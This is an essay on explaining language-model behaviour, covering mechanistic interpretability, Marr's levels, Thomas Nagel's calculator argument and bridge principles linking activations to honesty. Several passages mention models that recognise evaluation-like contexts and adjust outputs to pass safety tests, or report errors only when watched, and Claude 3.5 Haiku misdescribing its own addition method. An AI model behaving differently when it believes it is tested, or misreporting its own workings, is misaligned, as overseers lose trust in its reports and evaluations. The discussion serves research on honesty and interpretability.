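# Explaining a trained model's behaviour, as distinct from its mechanism

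## The question: why this output, and why a correct or honest one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts over many examples. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. For some outputs, researchers can now trace part of the computation that led to them. Someone who can follow that computation from a question to the model's answer knows something about why the answer appeared. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether they also know why the answer was correct, or why the model was honest in giving it.

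### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In one common design, that function replaces any negative total with zero. For example, if a unit of this kind has two inputs and the weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the unit passes on 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, and the unit passes on 0. The results, 5 and 0, are activations, the numbers a network computes internally for one particular input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, of which a large language model has billions, stay fixed as the network runs.

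Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers, and each layer uses these lists to compute results, which it adds to them. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Ordinary software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Training sets a network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. The training algorithm adjusts them in response to the network's mistakes so that performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers first train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material (pre-training). Then they refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are verifiably correct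 (post-training). No step in this process specifies how the network should add two numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for mechanisms inside trained networks. A mechanism here is the set of internal parts, and the causal relations among them, that turns an input into an output. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports causal claims with interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state made to see how the output changes.

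Explaining a model's output is hard even with full access to the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher with the model in hand can read every weight, compute the output for any input and repeat any experiment exactly. Such researchers still usually do not know how the network performs a given task. Hardly anyone would learn how a model adds from a complete printout of the multiplications that take it from "36 + 59" to "95".

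### Three questions about one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces 95 when given 36 + 59. They found that one internal pathway estimates the sum, another determines its last digit, and the two combine to give the answer. At least three facts about this episode might call for explanation, and it matters a good deal which one a person has in mind. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum.

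The simplest thing to explain is why the model produced the token "95" rather than "94" or "blue". A researcher answers this *token question* by tracing the causal history from the input to the high probability for "95". Nothing in that history depends on 95 being the right answer. If the model had produced 85, the researcher could have traced that token with the same tools.

The *correctness question* asks why the model produced the right answer. Being right is a behavioural property, meaning a feature of what a model does, described without mentioning its internals. It also depends on a fact outside the network, that 36 and 59 make 95. A program that prints "95" whatever anybody types would answer "36 + 59" correctly, but only by luck, because the question happened to have that answer. Its mechanism would fully explain why "95" appeared. So a complete answer to the token question can leave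 the correctness question almost entirely unanswered. In Haiku, the steps of the mechanism are connected in some way to the sum of the two numbers, and an explanation of its correctness has to include that connection.

Another question, the *reliability question*, is why the model usually gives right answers to questions like this one. An answer has to explain a pattern over many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, recorded how parts of the model respond to all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The choice of inputs matters because a method that works for two-digit numbers might fail for twenty-digit numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states the general rule that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

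Answering the token question for many outputs does not answer the question about reliability. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue this with the case of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the part of the picture that influenced the output, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. When researchers looked inside the model, they found units that respond both to images of a thing and to written words for it. This finding allowed them to explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

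Research practice already reflects part of this division. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits, which are sub-networks of components and connections that jointly contribute to some behaviour. Some researchers trace how the model arrives at its output for a single query. Others define a capability by a collection of queries that exercise it, then look for the smallest set of components that recovers the model's performance on that collection. Both groups judge a circuit by how well it matches the model, so they need arithmetic to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

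### The same questions about an honest report

Suppose the model had answered 85 and, when the user asked it to check, had written that 85 was a mistake. One can ask why it produced those words, why the report was truthful, and why the model usually reports its mistakes.

Like the program that always prints "95", a model might apologise for an error whenever a user asks it to check its work. Its report would be true on this occasion, since there was an error, but it would have written the same thing after a correct answer. Reliability is also hard to establish by testing. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluation-like contexts and adjusts its outputs to them. One model might report errors because the conversation resembles a test, and another because something in its activations registers the error. Their reports could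 match on every test but differ in ordinary use.

Honesty is also harder to pin down than correctness. Anyone can check 95 with pencil and paper, and a user can often check whether a report was true, but that does not settle whether it was honest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual philosophical view that a liar asserts something they do not believe, so someone who is simply mistaken says something false without lying. Whether language models have beliefs, or make assertions at all, is highly controversial.

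When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added two numbers to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but they had found the model using a different one. Their explanation is that the model learned to add through one process and learned to give explanations through another, by imitating those in its training data. If so, the reply looks more like an error than a lie, though nobody could have determined that from the reply alone.

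An accurate self-report would also have needed careful interpretation. Williams and colleagues note that early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only accuracy. A model can be accurate about itself without access to the particular internal state it describes, by inferring from what it has learned about similar systems, much as a person can correctly say that his liver is filtering his blood.

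### Marr's three levels

In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist David Marr, writing about vision, proposed a scheme that researchers still use to sort such questions. He illustrated it with a supermarket cash register, which he thought one had to understand at three levels.

The top level, which Marr called the computational level, covers what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr observed that these conditions define the mathematical operation of addition.

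The next level down is the algorithm, together with a way of representing the numbers. For example, a machine might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. Another machine could add using binary digits and a different procedure. The lowest level is the physical form. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

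To explain why the bill was right, we need a fact from each level. Addition is the right operation for combining prices, the carrying procedure computes addition, and the circuits carry out that procedure. Without the top level, we could still explain why certain figures appeared on the display, but we would have no standard for judging them right or wrong.

Several authors have applied the scheme to language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) matches the levels to the function that shapes a model, the solutions the model seems to find, and how its weights and units realise those solutions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places the methods of explainable AI only at the lower two levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the lowest level to be the multiplication of activations by weights and the hardware that does it. They say there is almost nothing left to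 find out formally about this level, which leaves the open work at the higher levels.

### Why the matter is unsettled

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it yields. Such an explanation is *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product with its search tools and other software. It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions. It is *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps, and it is *falsifiable*. They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with statistical explanations, explanations from general laws, and what they call telic explanations, which account for a thing by its purpose or function, such as saying that the heart is there to pump blood.

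The contrast matters for the correctness question because an explanation at Marr's top level states the goal of a computation and why it is appropriate, which sounds very much like a telic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at that level too, but it is not obvious that these can also be causal, unless there is a way to state what a network computes in purely causal terms.

Their standard for a good explanation also leaves the correctness question open. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations over some range of inputs, so matching the final output is not enough. This demanding test rules out many stories that merely sound plausible, but an explanation could pass it perfectly for a network that adds badly. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation fits the model, so explaining why an output is correct also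 requires comparing the model with arithmetic.

Williams and colleagues think it is misleading to present the study of mechanisms as an alternative to the study of behaviour. Researchers often do so for a fair reason, since, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs may compute them in radically different ways. But on the philosophical accounts Williams and colleagues draw on, a mechanism is always the mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and somebody has to identify and describe that phenomenon before looking for its mechanism. Researchers already use behaviour when they intervene on a component and watch the output. According to Williams and colleagues, they have neglected its other uses, such as mapping the odd cases in which a model breaks down, since different algorithms tend to fail in different patterns.

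That argument is mainly about how facts about behaviour help people find mechanisms. It leaves open what a mechanism, once found, explains about behaviour that people describe as correct or honest. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) get closer to this question in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They ask researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation must capture. They also warn that showing that a component matters to an output does not show what the component does.

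### The parts of an explanation

An explanation of a correct or honest output has several parts and can fail at any of them. The researcher has to state what is being explained, since "the model wrote 95" and "the model answered correctly" describe the same event but may need different explanations. Activations are not labelled "correct" or "honest", so the researcher also needs a statement linking internal states to behavioural terms, which philosophers of science call a bridge principle. The causal account needs evidence from interventions that the model's parts do what the researcher thinks they do. The researcher also has to specify whether the account covers one sum, all two-digit sums, or anything users may type in the future.

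The remaining part of the question is where the mechanism came from. An engineer who designs a calculator chooses its circuits because they add. The model's mechanism came from training, which kept whatever changes to the weights improved performance on the training examples. People disagree about whether that history belongs in the explanation of why the model gets its sums right.

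## Thomas Nagel's requirement: an event is explained under a description

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel uses the example of a pocket calculator to argue that a complete physical account of a device can fail to explain why its answers are right. The book is about how conscious beings came to exist, and many reviewers thought it badly wrong. The calculator appears briefly, in a passage about what any explanation has to achieve (pages 45 to 48).

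### From causes to descriptions

Thomas Nagel imagines that biologists have traced the whole physical history of how animals with complex brains evolved, and that having such a brain is necessary and sufficient for being conscious. The biologists would then know what causes consciousness, but Nagel denies that they would have explained it. He writes that "merely to identify a cause is not to provide a significant explanation." Someone who adds that creatures with these brains just are conscious, as a brute fact, has reported a connection without making sense of it.

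Nagel accepts that some things have no explanation of the kind he wants. Several members of a family might die in quick succession, one from a stroke and another from falling off a ladder, for example. If the causes are unrelated, listing them accounts for every death but does not explain why the deaths came so close together, which was a coincidence. If the relatives had all eaten the same poisonous mushrooms, the poison would explain the cluster as well as each death in it.

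Nagel thinks the systematic features of the world, such as regularities, patterns and functional organisation, call for an explanation, and the more often they turn up, the harder it is to put them down to coincidence. His general principle is that causation relates the events themselves, but an explanation is always of "an event under a description" and must show "why it was likely that an event of that type occurred".

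An event under a description is an event considered as one of a certain type. Alan Thomas (2018), in *Intelligibility All the Way Down*, a study of the book, points out that descriptions introduce generality into explanation. Describing some events as "several deaths in one family", rather than "the deaths of these people", puts them in a class with other clusters of deaths that may or may not have had a common cause.

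Nagel's other example is a calculator. A person enters 3 + 5 and the display shows 8. An engineer could explain physically why a figure of that shape appeared by following the current from the keys to the lit segments of the display. According to Nagel, this would not explain why the calculator produced the right answer. To explain that, one has to cite the algorithm that governs the device and "the intention of the designer to give it a physical realization". The same event belongs to two types, lighting those segments and giving the right answer, and the physics of the circuit explains only why an event of the first type occurred.

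Returning to animals, Nagel argues that a theory might show that organisms with complex behaviour were likely to evolve, and these organisms might all be conscious. The theory would still have to show why *conscious* organisms were likely.

Nagel's wording varies on how likely an explanation must make an event. On page 32 of *Mind and Cosmos*, he asks for "a significant likelihood" and then for a consequence that is "unsurprising if not inevitable". A one-in-five chance might count as significant, but it would hardly make the result unsurprising.

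### What the calculator example is about

In *Two Perspectives on Thomas Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, a double review with the critic P. N. Furbank, the novelist Louis B. Jones retells Nagel's calculator example as a point about meaning. Jones marvels that a pattern of pixels means something, which only a conscious mind can see. How it does so is a real question, but a faulty calculator that wrongly answers 9 also displays a figure that any reader understands. Nagel asks why the calculator's answer was right, which even a perfect theory of meaning would leave unexplained.

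It is less clear that the example needs more than a causal explanation. The family deaths certainly do not, since a doctor who knows the full causal history of each death also knows whether the deaths are connected. The calculator does have a purpose, but its designer's intention is itself a cause, in the ordinary sense that the circuit would have been different if the designer had not wanted it to add.

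The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2012), reviewing the book for *Boston Review*, makes a similar point about purposes in general. The statement "Sally went to the park at 8:30 because there were fireworks at 9" explains what she did by citing something later, and it is true because she already knew about the fireworks and wanted a good seat. Flowers have bright petals because these attract pollinators, and that is true because there was selection for bright colours among plants whose pollinators could see them. Sober has no objection to statements about purpose when causes of this sort make them true.

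On this reading, the calculator example shows that an explanation of why an answer is correct has to include causes earlier than the key presses and describe some of the causes in terms of arithmetic. The example supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that correctness has no causal explanation.

### What other philosophers require

Donald Davidson had separated causation from causal explanation half a century earlier. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of the *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. It is true that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, because one event causes another however anybody describes them. But this is a poor explanation of why the catastrophe happened, and nobody would look for a law connecting events reported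 on those pages. Nagel draws the same distinction and also requires an explanation to show that the event was likely.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of the subject began with the deductive-nomological model, of which Carl Hempel gave the most influential statement. On this model, to explain something is to deduce a statement of it from general laws and particular facts. Where the laws are only statistical, Hempel required them to make the outcome highly probable. Either way, someone who knew the laws and facts beforehand would have had good grounds to expect the outcome.

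Descriptions also matter in Hempel's model, because what one deduces is always a sentence that describes the event in a particular way. The laws of electronics, a calculator's wiring and the key presses imply that the display shows 8. Together with the premise that 3 + 5 = 8, they imply that the display shows the right answer. This deduction seems to meet Hempel's conditions, and a similar one works for a calculator that has jammed and shows 8 whatever anybody types. Since the working calculator's correctness can be deduced from its physics and the arithmetic, the lack of a deduction cannot be the reason if the physics fails to explain that correctness.

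In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to why-questions and argued that a question's wording does not fully determine its meaning. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than threw it away. Each version has its own contrast class, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. Contrast classes do not separate the two questions about the calculator, at least for a single sum. Since 8 is the only right answer to 3 + 5, "why 8 rather than another figure?" and "why the right answer rather than a wrong one?" exclude the same outcomes.

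Van Fraassen's account also includes a relevance relation, which does separate the two questions because it determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. Facts about currents are relevant to one question, and facts about addition to the other. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he had put almost no limits on this relation, so an astrologer could explain a president's death by declaring the positions of the planets relevant to it.

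James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) supplies the kind of limit they wanted. It holds that an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The working calculator and the jammed one both show 8 for 3 + 5, but if the user had entered 3 + 6, the working one would have shown 9 and the jammed one 8 again. An account of how the display depends on the keys therefore distinguishes the two devices.

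David Lewis is the best-known philosopher who thinks that causes are enough. In *Causal Explanation*, he argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. The information can be negative. If an intelligence agent happened to be in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "it was a coincidence" is informative because it rules out a certain kind of connection between the agent's presence and the death. Lewis can therefore accept everything about the family deaths. But he thinks the description of an event helps to determine which part of its causal history a person wants to hear about, while Thomas Nagel thinks it helps to determine whether there is an explanation at all.

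Angela Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, takes a position in between. She keeps a broadly causal approach but argues that the causal facts about an event alone do not determine whether an explanation is adequate, and that scientists give distinct explanations of a single event. This seems right about the calculator. The engineer who traces the current and the one who describes the adding circuit both correctly report causes.

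### Unlikely events

The likelihood condition has attracted the most criticism, and it holds up poorly. Gary Gutting, writing in Commonweal, objects that every result of spinning a roulette wheel is improbable. On a wheel with 37 pockets, the chance of a 22 is about 2.7 per cent, but Gutting thinks it right to explain a 22 by saying that such a result will occur every so often. He observes that Thomas Nagel does not discuss cases like this and seems to think, without saying why, that consciousness is too remarkable to be explained this way.

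Philosophers of science had made this case against Hempel decades earlier. Richard Jeffrey compared the probable and improbable outcomes of one chance process. Suppose a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads. Whether it lands heads or tails, one can give the same description of the coin, the toss and the odds, and there is nothing more to know. Jeffrey concluded that we understand both outcomes equally well.

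Salmon went further and held that explanatory facts need not make an outcome probable, as long as they change its probability. A standard example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, most of whom never get it. A doctor who attributes a patient's paresis to syphilis has still explained something. Peter Railton (1978) considered an atomic nucleus that decays by chance. For uranium-238, the probability of decay in any given hour is about two in a hundred trillion. Railton's explanation derives the probability from physical theory and adds that the nucleus did decay, and he considered this explanation complete.

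Sober applies the objection to *Mind and Cosmos*. Suppose the universe had to pass through 200 stages before consciousness appeared, with a 99 per cent chance of getting from each to the next. There are 199 steps, so the chance of completing them all is 0.99^199, or about 0.135. A theory that described each step correctly would explain a good deal about how consciousness arose. If "likely" means a probability above one half, the condition implies that this theory is either wrong or seriously incomplete, merely because there are many steps.

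High probability is not enough for an explanation. Sober imagines buying a lottery ticket on Monday, winning on Tuesday and spending lavishly on Wednesday. Given the spending, he probably won, but the spending does not explain the win. *Times Higher Education*'s review of *Mind and Cosmos* (2013) distinguishes explaining why something occurred from making its likelihood intelligible. Showing that an event was likely explains only why it might have happened, and an unlikely event may still have an explanation.

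A defender could reply that the roulette player who asks why the ball landed on 22 *rather than* 23 gets no answer. Lewis accepts this, since he thinks we can explain chance events but never why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. But this limit applies to probable outcomes too, so it does not rescue the condition. If the coin lands heads and the process is truly a matter of chance, the 90 per cent probability of heads does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails.

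The condition may appeal partly because probability has a different use, as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Suppose a device gives the right last digit for twenty sums in a row. A device that picks digits at random would have a 1 in 10^20 chance of doing this, so almost anyone would conclude that the device does not pick at random. The improbability of the run is a good reason to reject that hypothesis in favour of one that makes the run more probable. It does not follow that an outcome has no explanation if the true hypothesis makes it improbable.

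### No coincidence

A weaker condition fits both of Thomas Nagel's examples. An explanation of an event under a description should show that it is no coincidence that the event fits the description. David Owens, in *Causes and Coincidences* (1992), defined a coincidence as an event whose parts have independent causes, such as a series of unconnected deaths in one family.

This condition works better for improbable events. Sober gives the example of parents with two daughters. Each child has a one-in-two chance of being a girl, so the chance of two girls is one in four, and he thinks the story of eggs and sperm sheds light on the outcome even though it was unlikely. The story does explain how each child came to be a girl, but there is no further reason why they are *both* girls. Identical twin girls, by contrast, came from one fertilised egg, which is normally enough to explain why they are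 the same sex, even though the chance that both would be girls was only about a half.

The likelihood condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a calculator's right answer to be more than a coincidence. Suppose an old calculator has a loose contact that leaves the screen blank nineteen times in twenty. The rest of the time, the circuit adds properly and displays the sum. On this occasion, someone enters 3 + 5 and it shows 8. A right answer was unlikely, but it was no coincidence that the figure that appeared was correct. The jammed calculator was certain to show 8, and so to answer 3 + 5 correctly, but its success was luck.

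One could try to save the likelihood condition by changing the description. The jammed calculator was certain to give the right answer to 3 + 5, but unlikely to give the right answer to whatever sum a user happened to enter. Sober makes a similar observation about Evelyn Marie Adams, who won the New Jersey lottery twice within four months in the 1980s. This was very improbable for her, but it was much less improbable that somebody would win some state lottery twice at some time. An event belongs to many types, and its probability depends on which one we consider, so anyone who requires likelihood has to say which type matters. For the jammed calculator, the natural way to choose is to ask what made its answer a matter of luck, which already relies on the idea of coincidence.

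Owens's definition does not apply neatly to correctness, however. A calculator's display has causes, but the fact that 3 + 5 = 8 has no causes or effects, so the two cannot have a common cause like the mushrooms. Nor can anyone ask what the calculator would have shown if 3 + 5 had been 9. A definition of coincidence in mathematics has to rest on something other than causes, a problem discussed in a later section. For a calculator, one can instead ask Woodward's questions about what it would have shown for other numbers. The match between the display and the sum is no coincidence if, because of how the circuit works, they would also have matched for other numbers.

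Even this leaves out how a device came to give the right answers. In a thought experiment, two devices each store the answers to all one hundred sums of two single digits and look up whichever one the user asks for. A manufacturer copied the first table from an arithmetic book. A random process filled the second and happened to get every entry right. The devices are physically the same and would give the same answers to the same questions. Yet the second is right by coincidence, which we could learn only from its history and not by studying its circuits.

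Thomas Nagel mentioned both an algorithm and a designer's intention, and the tables suggest why he might have needed both. The algorithm explains why a device with this structure gives right answers, and the intention explains why a device with this structure exists. For a trained network, something other than a designer's intention would have to explain why the structure exists.

Likelihood is relevant when the thing to explain is a frequency. If a calculator gets 97 per cent of its sums right, an explanation of its reliability fails if it implies that the calculator should get only half of them right. An explanation of a single right answer does not have to show that the answer was likely.

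### The criterion without the attack on materialism

Thomas Nagel used his requirement to argue that purely physical theories of evolution cannot be the whole truth, and that nature may contain principles directed towards certain outcomes. This argument needs the further claims that the appearance of consciousness was not an accident or a by-product, and that no physical theory could make it likely under that description. The calculator example supports neither claim, since a calculator is a physical object and nobody concludes from its right answers that physics needs revising.

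Sober questions the ban on explaining traits as by-products, using a case that Thomas Nagel himself accepts. Vertebrate blood is red because it contains haemoglobin. Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and the colour was a side effect. This adequately explains the redness, and Sober sees no reason to rule out the same kind of explanation for abstract reasoning, which Darwin thought was a by-product of selection for more practical kinds of reasoning.

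He also describes a common view among philosophers that materialists can accept the criterion, because explanation can depend on description even if everything is physical. When an economy goes into recession, something physical has changed, but quantum mechanics does not explain the recession. Economists can explain things that physicists cannot, even if the physics is correct. Davidson took a position of this general kind in "Mental Events" (1970). He held that every mental event is a physical event, though strict laws cover such events only under their physical descriptions.

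Alan Thomas traces the stronger demands to Thomas Nagel's rationalism, the conviction that the world is intelligible at every level. On this view, an explanation that stops at a brute fact is a sign that someone should look further. Critics who reject that conviction can keep the narrower requirement that an event is explained under a description. This requirement concerns what is being explained, and it applies whether or not the deepest laws of nature have explanations themselves.

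### Tests for correctness and honesty

Under Nagel's requirement, an explanation of why a language model correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59 must include something that would be false of a model that got the sum wrong. A trace of how the model produced the token "95" does not meet this requirement, because the same kind of trace would explain "85" equally well if the model had given that answer.

An explanation of why a model added correctly must also be false of a model that answers 95 to everything. It therefore needs a claim about other inputs, such as what the model would have written for 36 + 58, and the mechanism has to be the reason that claim is true. A researcher who has tested only one sum cannot yet make that claim, even with a complete record of the activations. An explanation of a success rate should also imply roughly the right rate, including the errors.

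The lookup tables set a further test, which an account of the mechanism alone may not meet. Someone can show that a set of weights computes sums without explaining why the network has weights that do so.

What a researcher has to explain about a model's report depends on whether the report is described as true or as honest. An honest report matches what the model takes the facts to be, if it has any view of them, even if the facts are otherwise. A model that apologises for an error whenever a user asks it to check its work may be telling the truth, but its apology does not depend on whether it registered an error. To explain a report of an error as honest, a researcher has to show that a different internal state would have produced a different answer to the same question. To explain why the report was also true, the researcher has to connect that state to the error.

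The choice of alternatives matters more here than in arithmetic. If a model reports its errors only when a conversation looks like a test, its reports in tests will still depend on its internal state in the way honesty seems to require. An explanation of why the model is honest, rather than why it gave one honest report, has to cover conversations in which it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

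## Linking internal states to behavioural terms: Ernest Nagel and his critics

To draw a conclusion about honesty from a network's activations, a researcher needs a bridge principle that connects the two. Physicists needed one for heat because the theory of molecules has no basic term for temperature. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of bridge principles in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

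### Deriving one theory from another

Ernest Nagel used "reduction" to mean explaining one theory, or a set of experimental laws, by a theory that usually belongs to another subject. Some reductions are not puzzling because the two theories share a vocabulary. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, for example, both use the terms "distance", "time" and "acceleration". Thermodynamics is harder to reduce to mechanics because its laws include the term "temperature", which mechanics lacks.

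The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* sets out his two conditions for these harder cases. *Connectability* requires bridge principles that link the missing terms to terms of the reducing theory. *Derivability* requires the laws of the reduced theory to follow logically once those principles are in place:

laws of the reducing theory + auxiliary assumptions + bridge principles ⟹ laws of the reduced theory

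Nagel's main example is the gas law pV = kT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature and k a constant for a given quantity of gas. The auxiliary assumptions are that the gas consists of a great many tiny, perfectly elastic molecules, that these exert forces only when they collide, and that their positions and velocities follow a certain statistical pattern.

In the usual textbook derivation, the gas fills a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall head-on at speed u bounces back and gives the wall a momentum of 2mu. It returns after a time of 2L/u, so it exerts an average force of mu²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V. With N molecules moving in all directions alike, only a third of the average squared speed v² counts towards any one wall, so pV = Nmv²/3. Since the mean kinetic energy of a molecule,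 E, is mv²/2, this becomes:

pV = (2/3)NE

The equation derived from mechanics resembles the gas law but has no term for temperature, so mechanics alone cannot yield the law. Ernest Nagel therefore adds the postulate that temperature is proportional to mean kinetic energy, (2/3)NE = kT. Substituting this into the equation gives pV = kT.

The word "temperature" gets its meaning from thermometers and other procedures, and it keeps that meaning after the reduction. The postulate therefore does not report what people mean by the word. As Ernest Nagel observes, someone who says a glass of milk is at 10°C is surely not asserting anything about molecules, and may never have heard of them. He regards the bridge principles of any significant reduction as hypotheses, which evidence can support or undermine.

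### A bridge principle for a network

For arithmetic, the derivation is as easy to complete as it was for the calculator. The only bridge principle it needs is that each numeral stands for its number, as "95" stands for ninety-five. Nobody disputes this, because it is just the convention for writing numbers.

For honesty, the schema looks like this:

1. In conversations of kind C, the network's internal states produce certain outputs in certain ways.
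2. In conversations of kind C, the model is honest if and only if its internal states and outputs are related in way H.
3. Therefore, in conversations of kind C where the states and outputs are related in way H, the model is honest.

Most of the difficulty is in saying what H is. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong and the user asks whether it made a mistake. Researchers find an internal state that controls the reply. When they switch the state on, the model writes that its answer was a mistake, and when they switch it off, the model stands by the answer. This is a fact about the mechanism and does not yet imply anything about honesty.

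To draw conclusions about honesty, the researchers need at least three more claims. One is that the model takes its answer to be wrong if and only if the state is on. Another is that writing "that was a mistake" counts as asserting it, which it would not if the model were writing dialogue for a play. A third is an account of honesty, for instance that an honest speaker asserts only what they take to be true. Together with the bridge principle, these claims imply that the model's reply is honest if and only if it admits a mistake when the state is on and denies one when the state is off.

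So H is a relation between a state and an assertion. A single activation pattern that appears whenever the model is honest might be a useful sign of this relation, but it would not be the relation itself. The claim about what the model takes to be true is also a bridge principle, and probably the hardest of the three to establish. The state might indicate only that the user sounds doubtful. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that errors activate the state whether or not the user sounds doubtful. It would also help to show that the state affects more than the reply, for example by making the model redo later steps that relied on the wrong answer.

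Ernest Nagel required that, before one theory is reduced to another, the terms of both have meanings fixed by explicit rules or established procedures. Otherwise, he thought, we can hardly decide whether the reduction has succeeded. He admitted that few sciences fully meet this standard. "Honest" falls much further short of it than "temperature" does, because philosophers disagree about whether language models believe or assert anything. Two researchers could therefore agree about every activation in a model and still disagree about whether the model was honest.

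### Why a correlation does not supply the principle

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. If a probe correctly sorts 98 of 100 test conversations into honest and dishonest ones, that accuracy alone does not justify completing the bridge principle with "if and only if the probe classifies the conversation as dishonest".

Over the ordinary range, the length of the column in a mercury thermometer tracks temperature very closely, but it is not the same thing as temperature. Ernest Nagel imagines a person who understands temperature only through such thermometers and hears that a certain substance melts at 15,000 degrees. The statement makes no sense to them, because mercury vaporises at a little above 350°C. Physicists can make sense of it because the same state of a body has other effects, such as changes in electrical resistance.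 A probe may likewise be accurate in the conversations used to test it and useless in others.

A probe trained to detect honesty may have learned to detect something else. If the honest examples came from instructing the model to tell the truth and the dishonest ones from instructing it to lie, the probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. More examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Attempts to find an internal mark of honesty face this problem, as a later section explains.

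Even a perfect match might not be enough. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that a bridge law must cover possible cases as well as actual ones. He also noted that two properties can be lawfully correlated even if they belong to separate events. The postulate about kinetic energy has more than a correlation in its favour, because it lets us derive the gas law from mechanics, and Maxwell and Boltzmann went on to derive other thermal laws in a similar way. A bridge principle for honesty should likewise lead to correct predictions about cases that weren't used to choose it.

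### Money, pain and other things with many realisations

The main objection to Ernest Nagel's model is that many properties have no single counterpart at the lower level. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in the 1960s, and the usual example is pain. If humans and octopuses both feel pain, and their brains are very different, then no single type of brain state is present whenever there is pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

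Fodor gave the objection its classic form. Suppose a science such as economics has a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. To reduce it to physics, we would need physical types P₁ and P₂ such that:

S₁ if and only if P₁

S₂ if and only if P₂

P₁ brings about P₂

All three statements would have to be laws. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Each monetary exchange is a physical event, and Fodor had no doubt that physics applies to it. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and would also have to cover every kind of money that people could have used. Fodor thought that if this list matched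 a natural category in physics, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

Jerry Fodor did not think that laws could contain lists of alternatives joined by "or". It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. He accepted that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat, but he denied that this is also a law.

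Fodor's alternative is close to what researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do. On his view, the main point of reduction is to set out the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of a higher-level science, and these mechanisms can differ from case to case. A generalisation about money or minds can therefore have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none, because one of its realisations may lack the usual effect. A rule about when a model reports its mistakes could fail for a similar reason, and the mechanism would explain the failure.

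### The square peg and the proportionate cause

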